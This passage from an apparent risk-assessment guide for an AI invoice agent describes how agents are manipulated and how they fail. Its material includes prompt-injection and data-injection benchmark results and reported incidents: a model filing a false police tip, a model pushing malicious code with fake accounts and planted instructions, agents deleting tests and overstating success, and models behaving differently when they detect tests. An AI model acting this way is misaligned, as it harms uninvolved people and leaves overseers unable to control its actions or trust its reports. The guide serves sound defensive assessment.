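A customer who talks a service agent into an undeserved refund is harder to classify, because the technique can be much the same as the supplier's. The case fits better under deliberate abuse by an authorised user, because the company invites customers to make requests and wants the agent to act on them, whereas an invoice is only evidence for a payment. The useful controls are also those for abuse, such as a cap on refunds, a check against the order record and a history of each customer's claims. Security researchers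 would call some of these conversations direct prompt injection, and a company would lose little by classifying them as attacks. If a customer asks politely, tells the truth and gets a refund that the policy forbids, the agent has made a mistake and the customer has not misused anything.

Finally, staff might start sending the invoice agent their expense claims. Taxi receipts have no purchase order, so somebody raises a general order for travel and the claims go through. This is also careless use rather than theft, but managers no longer check the claims, and the traces now include employees' hotel bills, which go to the outside monitoring service. If managers learn of this and let it continue, processing expense claims becomes part of the agent's purpose, and the company should assess it as a new use.

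### Writing a misuse scenario

The six-field template for scenarios works for accidents, but a misuse scenario also needs a person with a reason to act. Four more fields describe that person:

- **Actor:** who does it, by role.
- **Access:** what the actor can see and what the actor can change.
- **Gain:** what the actor gets out of it, which may be money, saved time or a rival's loss.
- **Effort:** the time, money, skill and risk of discovery involved.

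Assessors tend to be vague about an attacker's access, but readers need this detail to judge whether a scenario is realistic. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. They ran a public competition to attack AI agents. In each scenario, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email. The attacker sees the earlier conversation and knows exactly which action to trigger, but does not see the full definitions of the agent's tools. The organisers point out that real attackers would usually know less.

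The example below takes the manager with the brother and assumes that he can raise orders of up to $5,000 without a second signature.

| Field | Example: a relative's firm |
|---|---|
| Actor | A facilities manager whose brother owns a small cleaning firm. |
| Access | He can raise purchase orders up to $5,000 and knows that the agent approves invoices up to $10,000. He cannot change the agent or the ledger. |
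| Gain | $2,400 a month, shared with his brother. |
| Effort | About an hour a month. The firm is already an approved supplier because it once did real work. |
| Cause | He orders a monthly deep clean that nobody carries out. |
| Path | The brother sends an invoice. The agent matches it to the order and approves it, and the nightly run pays it. |
| Harm | The company loses $28,800 a year. |
| Who is affected | The company, and staff who work in a dirtier building than it is paying for. |
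| How it is noticed | A colleague asks when the cleaners came, or someone sees that the two men share a surname. |
| What can be undone | The company can dismiss the manager and sue the firm, but it cannot recall the payments. |

The invoices are close to the $2,500 average, so their size doesn't stand out. An auditor's quarterly sample of 200 invoices has about a 5% chance of including any of the three false ones. Even if it did, the auditor would find an invoice that matches its order.

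The effort field shows where a control would help. At present the manager needs only his brother's help. If the company required a second employee to confirm that each job was done, he would have to recruit a colleague or forge a confirmation, and either could expose him. At two minutes per invoice, confirming all 4,000 would take about 133 hours a month. The company could limit the rule to services, which usually come without a delivery note. If services made up a quarter of the invoices, the work would fall to about 33 hours. That is still a lot of time to prevent a $2,400 loss, but the same check would catch other false orders and some honest billing errors.

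### Tests of manipulation

No study reports how often people misuse invoice agents in practice. Researchers have tested how often attempts to manipulate agents succeed, and those results are mainly relevant to the effort field.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) contains the closest test to the refund case. Its benchmark has 100 scripts, spread over ten service settings, in which a customer seeks a concession that company policy does not allow. Zhang gave the scripts to five models and had two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, score every first reply from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer. Success rates were about 56% for airline support, 28% for a hotel front desk, and between 2% and 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing service and a second-hand marketplace. Adjusted for setting and judge, the customer's success rate ranged from 6.5% against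 Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2.

Each setting has only about ten scripts, so the airline result may reflect those scripts as much as it reflects airlines. The agents had no tools, so a success was a compliant reply rather than an actual payment. A real refund system might have blocked the payment, but a patient customer might also have succeeded on the fifth message. Companies cannot convert the percentages into expected losses, but differences this large are a good reason to test their own policies and instructions as well as their choice of model.

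Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested AI agents on StakeBench, a benchmark of 264 attacks on agents shopping in a simulated online store. They ran each attack three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 3,168 runs in all. Depending on the combination, attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs when the attacker's text was in material the agent came across, such as a product review, and in 77% to 92% when it was in the user's own request.

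Attacks against the shopper succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than one in five, so a company cannot take a completed task as evidence that nothing went wrong. Attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled the task. An attempt to make the agent buy a particular product succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs if the product was in the category the shopper wanted, but in 28% to 31% if it was not. If an attacker wants the invoice agent to approve one more invoice, that request is very close to the agent's normal work.

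Two smaller experiments are relevant to controls. In one, the researchers paired a malicious review with a star rating that contradicted it. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A real attacker would set the rating to match the review, so the company should likewise check an invoice against records that the supplier cannot write, such as the bank details already on file. In the other experiment, success rose from 71% to 97% when Wang and colleagues started the agent directly at the planted text. They attribute the increase to agents often going astray before they reached the text, so a more competent agent could be exposed to more attacks.

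### Planted data

An attacker can misuse an agent without giving it an instruction. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow its user's plan exactly and still send a transfer to a bank account the attacker chose.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied a version of this in which the model mistakes an attacker's text for a trusted record, such as a sender's name or the result of an earlier check. In an instruction attack, the model treats attacker's text inside untrusted data almost as if it were part of the agent's instructions, while in a data attack it treats that text almost as if it were trusted data. The agent then continues its assigned job, but with false facts. The invoice agent might, for example, accept a claim that a clerk had already confirmed a supplier's new bank account.

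The researchers ran 935 instruction attacks and 108 data attacks on agents built on GPT-5.2, in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction attacks and 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded. A filter on incoming text detected none of the data attacks. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request flagged 14 of the 108, but gave the right reason for only one.

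One defence stopped every data attack by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what the agent may do with it, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Rules on which actions the agent may take were a better tradeoff, reducing successful attacks to 22.2% while the agent still completed 81.4% of its tasks. Strict tracking might interfere less with a job as narrow as paying invoices than it did with these varied tasks, though nobody has shown this. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In related attacks on coding agents, the software displayed a confirmation prompt, but the explanation it gave the user was based on the same false record.

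### Results for newer models

Other tests from 2026 found success rates from 0.1% to 65%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 40 agent tasks, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers industrial documents, including procurement papers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two sets of results from tests by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition.

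| Test | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 3,000 trials on industrial document tasks | 65.1% overall, 62.8% in procurement |
| *INFUSE* | Text planted in material that agents read | 19.6% of attacked runs on average |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People competing for $40,000 in prizes | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic, fixed attacks | 1,804 attacks that had worked on several other models | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 tries |
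| Anthropic, trained attacker | An AI attacker with 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios | 9.26% of tries, and at least one success in 31 scenarios |

These figures cannot be used as a ranking because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions, studies of prompt injection use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. In the competition, for example, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it, which lowers the success rate. The organisers call their results an upper bound because their attackers knew more than real ones would. The extra knowledge supports that claim, but the rate is an average over people of very different skill, so an expert could exceed it.

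The two Claude Fable 5.1 results depend heavily on the attacker. Fable 5.1 looks very strong on the fixed attacks, where the best model from another developer failed 9.2% of the time within 15 tries and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. But an attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in most of them. Filters that inspect incoming text cut the number of scenarios in which this happened from 31 to 18. Anthropic regards this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker would not know the target so well and would risk detection with every try.

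A forger can email the invoice agent many times at almost no cost. If each email independently had a 0.5% chance of working, 100 emails would give a 39% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent. If a 9.26% chance had applied equally to all 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken every one, yet nine were never broken. Some set-ups are much weaker than others, and the company cannot tell from an average whether its own is one of them. It would learn more by testing attacks on a copy of its own agent.

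Buying the most capable model does not replace that test. In *INFUSE*, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The trained attacker broke 7 of the 40 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, far fewer than with Fable 5.1. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, so a company that copies a published rate into its register should record the model and the date next to it.

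A model can also resist outside attacks and still agree to help with harm. Without Anthropic's product safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious tasks on a simulated computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company could not use the injection scores to judge whether the model would help its managers deceive suppliers.

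### Can anyone list misuse in advance?

A sceptic could say that scenarios are of little use, because a system that reads ordinary language can be misused in unlimited ways. The results on planted data support this. An assessor who had tested for hidden instructions and found that 0.2% of those attacks succeeded would have had good reason to feel safe, but about half of the data attacks would still have worked. Dziemian and colleagues add that new attacks easily get past defences that had a 0% attack success rate in earlier tests.

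The usual reply is that the routes are unlimited but the harmful end results are few. With its present powers, the invoice agent can do harm in about five ways:

- It pays someone the company does not owe.
- It pays the wrong amount, or pays twice.
- It fails to pay someone the company does owe.
- It makes a false entry in the ledger.
- It discloses confidential information.

Wang and colleagues built StakeBench on the same principle, using 12 harmful objectives rather than a list of tricks. The advantage is that a control on an end result works regardless of what caused it. If the payment system sends money only to accounts that a clerk has confirmed by phone, it blocks a wrong payment whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a planted record, a mistyped account number or a method that nobody has invented yet.

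For an agent with few powers, the reply is mostly right, and an assessor should begin with the end results. The reply fails where a harmful result looks the same as a proper one. The facilities manager's scheme ends in a $2,400 payment to an approved cleaning firm, and so does a month of real cleaning. "Pays someone the company does not owe" is on the list, but the agent can't recognise such a payment because it can't tell whether anyone cleaned the building. Split bills raise a similar problem because each half looks proper on its own.

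A list can also omit the people who are harmed. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for reporting whether an attack succeeded without showing who was harmed, such as a seller who lost trade. An assessor who thinks mainly about the company's money could easily forget the third item on the list above, and so overlook the joiner who waits six weeks for payment.

The reply is weakest for agents with broad powers. If the company gave its agent a web browser to look up suppliers, the agent could also place orders, post messages or change account settings on any site it could reach. The end results would be nearly as varied as the routes to them, so the company would do better to restrict the browser to a few named sites than to extend the list.

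Even a complete list of end results would not be enough to rate the risks, because the likelihood of each result depends on how it could be reached. A theft of $9,000 might happen weekly or almost never, depending on who could do it and how much effort it would take. The assessor therefore needs to describe at least one or two plausible scenarios that lead to each end result. If somebody discovers another route, the company can revise the rating without starting again. A new use of the agent is a bigger change because it can add end results to the list. Once staff send it their expense claims, it can also reimburse a private holiday or reveal an employee's medical bill, and an assessor who had considered only suppliers would have listed neither.

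## Model failure without an attacker

The invoice agent would still make mistakes if everyone who dealt with it were honest. A model failure is a wrong output or action by the model that no attacker caused. Three other problems can produce the same ledger entry, and an assessor has to tell them apart because they need different fixes.

Suppose a company owes a stationery supplier $90.00 on an open purchase order and pays $9,000. If the model received the text "$90.00" and wrote 9,000, the model failed. If the program that turns scanned pages into text dropped the decimal point, that tool failed and the model correctly copied the figure it received. If the supplier's clerk typed $9,000 on the invoice by mistake, the input data were wrong. In each case, human oversight also failed if someone at the company read the day's list of approvals, saw $9,000 for printer paper and let it through.

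An investigator can usually identify the cause from the trace by comparing the scanned page, the text the model received and the figure it sent to the ledger, and finding the first place where they differ. A better model would fix only the first of the four problems. It is less clear whether the model has failed when it copies a wrong figure that a careful clerk would have queried. That depends on whether the company gave the agent the job of querying odd amounts, so the company should write down what it expects before testing.

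### Kinds of failure

| Kind | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Misreading | A supplier sends a $600 credit note, which reduces what the company owes. The agent treats it as an invoice and pays $600, so the company is $1,200 worse off than it should be. |
| Invention | An invoice has no order number. The agent fills in a number that belongs to a different order from the same supplier. |
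| Inconsistency between runs | An invoice includes a delivery charge that is not on the order. The agent holds it on Monday and approves an identical copy on Tuesday. |
| Decline as conditions change | A large supplier redesigns its invoices and prints the total before tax where the final total used to be. The agent underpays every one. |
| Satisfying the letter of a goal | Managers ask for every invoice to be settled or queried within two days. The agent sends pointless queries about the hard ones. |
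| Acting beyond what was authorised | The agent cannot match an invoice to an order, finds that it is able to create orders, and creates one that matches. |

Inconsistency does more damage than the table suggests, because suppliers resend unpaid invoices. If the agent wrongly approves an invoice one time in ten, and the supplier innocently sends it four times, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 34%. A company that tested this invoice once would probably have seen the agent hold it.

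It is hard to notice when an agent satisfies only the letter of a goal, because the result looks like success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one it could not get to work, then reported that it had updated the whole set. A manager who looked only at the invoice agent's two-day figures would be in the same position as that user.

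A model's performance can decline even if the model doesn't change. If a supplier adopts a new layout, for example, the failure rate that a company measured in spring may be wrong by autumn.

### Measuring a failure rate

The company measures the agent's failure rate by taking a random sample of its real invoices, having people work out the correct result for each, running the agent on the same invoices and counting the differences. People often conclude too much from a sample in which the agent made no errors.

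If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is 2.95%, and after 300 it is 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Bad invoices a month at that rate |
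|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 118 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 12 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

Some researchers use the Wilson interval, which has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Its upper limit is 3.7% after 100 trials with no failures and 1.3% after 300. The upper limit from either method is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the evidence, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

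To support a claim that the agent makes no more than about one mistake a month, a tester would have to check three months of invoices and find no errors. Smaller tests can't reliably separate a good model from a mediocre one. A model that misreads one total in 500 has a 55% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error, while one that misreads one in 10,000 has a 97% chance. Even when a test finds failures, the failure rate remains uncertain. Three failures in 300 trials give an estimate of 1%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, or from about 14 to 116 bad invoices a month.

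The bound also depends on the sample. If credit notes make up 1% of the company's post and the agent gets every one of them wrong, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. The company should test such documents separately, and in larger numbers than a random sample would include. Running 20 invoices five times each produces 100 trials but only 20 different invoices, so the bound for 100 does not apply to invoices in general. The repeats measure how consistently the agent handles the same invoice.

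### Approvals that never take effect

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to apply these bounds and why not every failure should be attributed to the model. Deng, Lu and colleagues start with two requirements for human approval, that rejected work stops and that approved work gets done. They measure the two separately because an agent that did nothing would meet the first requirement perfectly.

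Deng and colleagues tested three models on 100 customer-service cases from a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model ran each case twice, once with the proposed action approved and once with it rejected. They checked the results in the shop's records rather than relying on the agent's account. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. No model carried out a rejected action, and Deng and colleagues give 3.7% as the upper bound on the rate at which each model would do so.

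All three models ran the same 100 cases, and a company that uses one model gains little from the good record of the other two, so it would be a mistake to pool them and claim the lower bound for 300 clean trials. Some of the seven unfinished approvals are not clear errors. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, it found that an exchange would change the price and asked for confirmation, which many companies would want.

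The study also has some of the few results on how agents perform when researchers repeat a task. With five runs of each approved case, the three models completed 474, 490 and 494 of 500 runs. In a further test, GPT-6.1-Sol ran 20 selected tasks five times each. It succeeded in 96 of the 100 runs, but succeeded every time on only 17 of the 20 tasks. The company should report both figures, because an agent that has an 80% chance of completing a task once has only a 33% chance of completing it five times in a row. The researchers picked the 20 tasks partly for their earlier results, so 17 in 20 is not an estimate for agents in general, and four failures are too few to show whether errors are concentrated in particular tasks.

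Adding a running list of approved but unfinished work to the original prompt brought all three models to 150 completions out of 150. On the tasks where a direct comparison is possible, the improvement could be due to chance, but the change is easy enough to try anyway.

The larger losses came from the software around the model. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, kept a record of each approval when a task paused and resumed, but in half of the approved cases (336 of 672) it never restarted the approved step. After the researchers repaired the framework's bookkeeping, all 672 approved steps ran. Another framework, Google's ADK, lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply. In n8n, a tool for automating office processes, four of 59 public workflows performed the protected action after a person clicked Reject. Three of the four never checked which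 button the person pressed.

At the invoice company, the first of these faults would look like the agent failing to do its task. A clerk approves a $12,000 invoice, nothing happens, and the supplier phones a month later. Replacing the model would not fix this. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose such faults and state that their figures do not estimate how common the faults are in use, so the company should use their method to test its own system instead of relying on their percentages. It could test both approval and rejection on the same ten invoices and check the results in the ledger.

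A click-through check could not easily reproduce one of the banking tests, in which a customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another payment used up part of the money. The agent made the transfer anyway in all four approved runs of this kind. An invoice that a clerk approves on Friday can likewise be wrong by Monday if the supplier cancels the order in between.

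### Errors over many steps

The agent takes many steps to process an invoice, from opening the email to writing the ledger entry. If there are 20 steps, each is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The agent would then make at least one mistake on about 730 of the 4,000 invoices each month. For 99% of runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

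*Trustworthy Agentic AI* puts compounding errors first among the features that set agents apart from a model used once. The 82% figure is only a starting point, and real agents can do better or worse.

They can do better because errors cluster. The hard invoices, such as faint scans, tend to go wrong at several steps, while clean ones go wrong at none. In the extreme case, 1% of invoices fail at every step and the rest never fail. The accuracy of each step is still 99%, but 99% of runs are clean. Agents also recover from errors. The ledger may refuse an order number that does not exist, and the agent then looks again. If checks like this catch nine errors in ten, the chance of a run with no uncorrected error rises to 98%. (That assumes the checks do not share the model's weaknesses, which the next section takes up.)

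The share of clean runs can also be lower than predicted, for a less obvious reason. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, at least 80% of runs must be clean, however the errors depend on one another, because 20 chances of 1% add up to at most 20%. A lower figure means that the steps are less accurate in a long run than they were in single-step tests. This can easily happen, because by step 15 the model is working from a long record, or from a summary of it that has lost a detail. If accuracy is 99% for the first ten steps and 97% for the last ten, only 67% of runs are clean.

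Early errors also make failed runs more damaging, though not more frequent. Once the agent has the wrong supplier, it may search the wrong orders, accept the wrong bank account and write a note explaining why everything matches. A company that counts this as one error will get the error rate right but may badly underestimate the loss. It should therefore test the handling of whole invoices, from email to ledger, and use tests of single steps to find where errors begin.

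### A false tip to the police

The examples so far come from an invented company and a simulated shop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four groups of failures that reached real organisations. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Anthropic, the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

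The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. In an automated test, it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, which had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

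This case combines two kinds of failure from the table above, since the model invented a fact and then acted on it in a way nobody had wanted. The people who set up the test share the responsibility. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A person would have understood that a murder inquiry was off limits. The invoice company should expect similar gaps in any list of forbidden actions, and giving the model a tool that could not submit forms would have closed this one.

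Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip and, when they looked, found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

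Both judgements can be right. The impact was minimal, but only because a spam filter happened to stop the tip, and nothing on Anthropic's side would have stopped an investigator from acting on it in July. An assessor who rated the risk from the outcome alone would underestimate it. The delay matters even more for an agent in constant use. In 72 days the invoice agent would process about 9,500 invoices, and a fault that began on the first day could affect any of them.

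Fortune also quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Persistence is useful in an agent up to a point. The invoice agent should try a second spelling of a supplier's name before it gives up, but it should not create the missing order. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

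### The UK AI Security Institute's test incident

A more serious incident happened in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could complete a cybersecurity challenge by retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

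In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through public software whose maintainer had no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model exceeded its authority while pursuing a legitimate task. Nobody had attacked it or asked it to go outside the simulated network.

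Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as personas, as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They stopped just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work it relied on, adding statements that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

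After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and with 16 additions it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

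As the task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion contributes to it, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

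They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two zeros have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 stopped short, the reasons in its traces were mostly about scope or harm. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, such as trouble getting an account, so it might well have gone further where the attack was easier. An upper bound calculated from a clean result applies only to the test conditions, and the reasons in the traces can show how easily that result could change under other conditions.

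These findings all come from cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers offer no evidence on how far they apply elsewhere. An invoice agent is not meant to break into anything, so the company should not put 60% or even 1% in its register. The gap between what an agent says and what it does deserves more attention. An agent's statement that it would never approve an invoice without a valid order is very weak evidence, though many assessors would naturally ask about this and record the answer. They should instead put such an invoice in a busy queue and see what the agent does.

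### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Testing is the obvious substitute for asking, but its value depends largely on whether an agent behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In its work on simulating deployment before a release, OpenAI gives two reasons to doubt test results. People build tests around problems they have already seen, so the tests may not reflect the full range of real use, and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested.

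The second problem affected the UK study. The newer Claude models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to note in their reasoning that the scenario might be a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the models had improved or had become better at spotting tests. Anthropic's own testing of its latest models does not resolve this either. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, but did not report how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

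There is one small, direct measurement for a closely related model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them tentative.

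Safety tests can make agents look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

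The two findings fit together. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test concerned behaviour. A model may push past a warning to finish the job if it thinks the test is of skill, but it stops if it thinks the test is of conduct. If this is right, the company cannot correct for the effect by adding a margin to its test results, because it would not know whether to adjust them up or down.

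The usual response is to measure real use instead. Zhang, of the research group Transluce, used a language model to judge the records of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Real records avoid the problem of artificial tests, but a rate from one group of users evidently does not apply to another, so the company needs figures from its own invoices.

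A narrow agent makes this fairly easy. The company can give the agent last month's 4,000 invoices, connect it to a copy of the ledger that can't make payments, and compare its decisions with what the clerks did at the time. The emails are real, so they contain little that would mark them as a test. If the agent handled all 4,000 invoices correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.075%, or three invoices a month.

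This is much better evidence than a general benchmark, but it has limits. The clerks made mistakes too, so someone has to investigate each disagreement, and errors the agent and the clerks share will go unnoticed. Last month's post also won't include invoice layouts introduced later. The copy of the ledger has to behave like the real one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the UK institute's simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, and an agent might similarly recognise a test if no payment in the ledger ever clears.

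A failure in a test is more informative than a pass because it shows that the agent can fail in that way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such failures seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Given the OpenAI results, though, the company should not assume that the failure will be as common in use as in the test. A pass does not rule out failures that the sample was too small to catch or that the setting did not provoke.

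Some failures will therefore appear only after launch, and the company will count only those it looks for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, which included a fourth case, from January, that was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The invoice company has far fewer records, but it could make the same mistake if it monitored the main mailbox and overlooked a branch office that forwards its invoices to the agent by another route.

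## How one error spreads to other systems

If nobody catches a mistake by the invoice agent, other software uses the result. For example, if the agent reads a $900 bill as $9,000, the wrong figure enters that night's payment run and, over the next few weeks, a tax return and the company's cash forecast. Downstream impact is harm to systems, organisations or people that receive an AI system's outputs or actions. A misreading and a forged invoice can have the same downstream impact, so assessors can use one map of the connections for both.

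### Three patterns of spread

In a chain, each system passes the error to the next. If the agent wrongly writes $9,000 to the ledger, the payment run reads that amount and requests it from the bank, which sends it. Somebody can stop the error at any handover, and a check that catches it protects every later system.

An error can also spread from one source to many places at once. If someone types the wrong tax rate into the agent's instructions, the agent applies it to all 4,000 invoices that month. Correcting one invoice doesn't fix the other 3,999, so the company needs to catch the error in the instructions. It could try a new instruction on 50 invoices before using it on the rest.

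In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness, even if no data pass between them. Suppose the company adds a second AI model to check the agent's approvals, and an invoice shows "90,00", a common European way of writing ninety. Both models read it as 9,000. The records then contain an approval and a confirmation, which look like two pieces of evidence but come from the same misunderstanding. The company needs a different kind of check, since more of the same kind would not help much here.

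### Mapping the connections

The company can map its connections in five steps:

1. List every system, file and person that reads the agent's outputs or obeys its actions. Access logs are a better starting point than design documents, because a colleague may have linked a spreadsheet to the ledger since launch.
2. Write down what each one does with what it receives.
3. For each link, note the delay before the error takes effect, what checks the input, whether anyone can reverse the effect, and who would notice.
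4. Treat each receiving system as a new source and repeat the first three steps, until a stopping rule applies.
5. Look for any model, data source or person that several checks depend on, since a fault there could defeat all of them.

Security teams use a related method called taint tracing, which IMDA recommends for complex agents. They map a system's workflows to see where untrusted data can travel. Here, the company also follows data it trusts.

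This table follows the $900 bill that the agent approved as $9,000, on an open purchase order.

| Receiving system | Delay | What checks the input | Can anyone reverse the effect? | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Seconds | The ledger program confirms that the order exists, but has no total to compare | Yes, a clerk can reverse the entry | A clerk who reads the day's approvals |
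| Payment run | Up to a day | It confirms only that the agent approved the invoice | Only before the run. Afterwards, the company has to ask for $8,100 back | The supplier's bookkeeper |
| Tax return | Up to three months | An accountant compares it with the ledger, which has the same error | Yes, with a correction, possibly with interest or a penalty | An auditor or inspector who asks for the original invoice |
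| Cash forecast | About a week | A manager looks at the monthly total, which is off by less than 0.1% | Yes, but not a loan that the company took out because of it | Probably nobody |
| Supplier record | Overnight | Nothing | Yes, but not approvals that relied on it in the meantime | Probably nobody |

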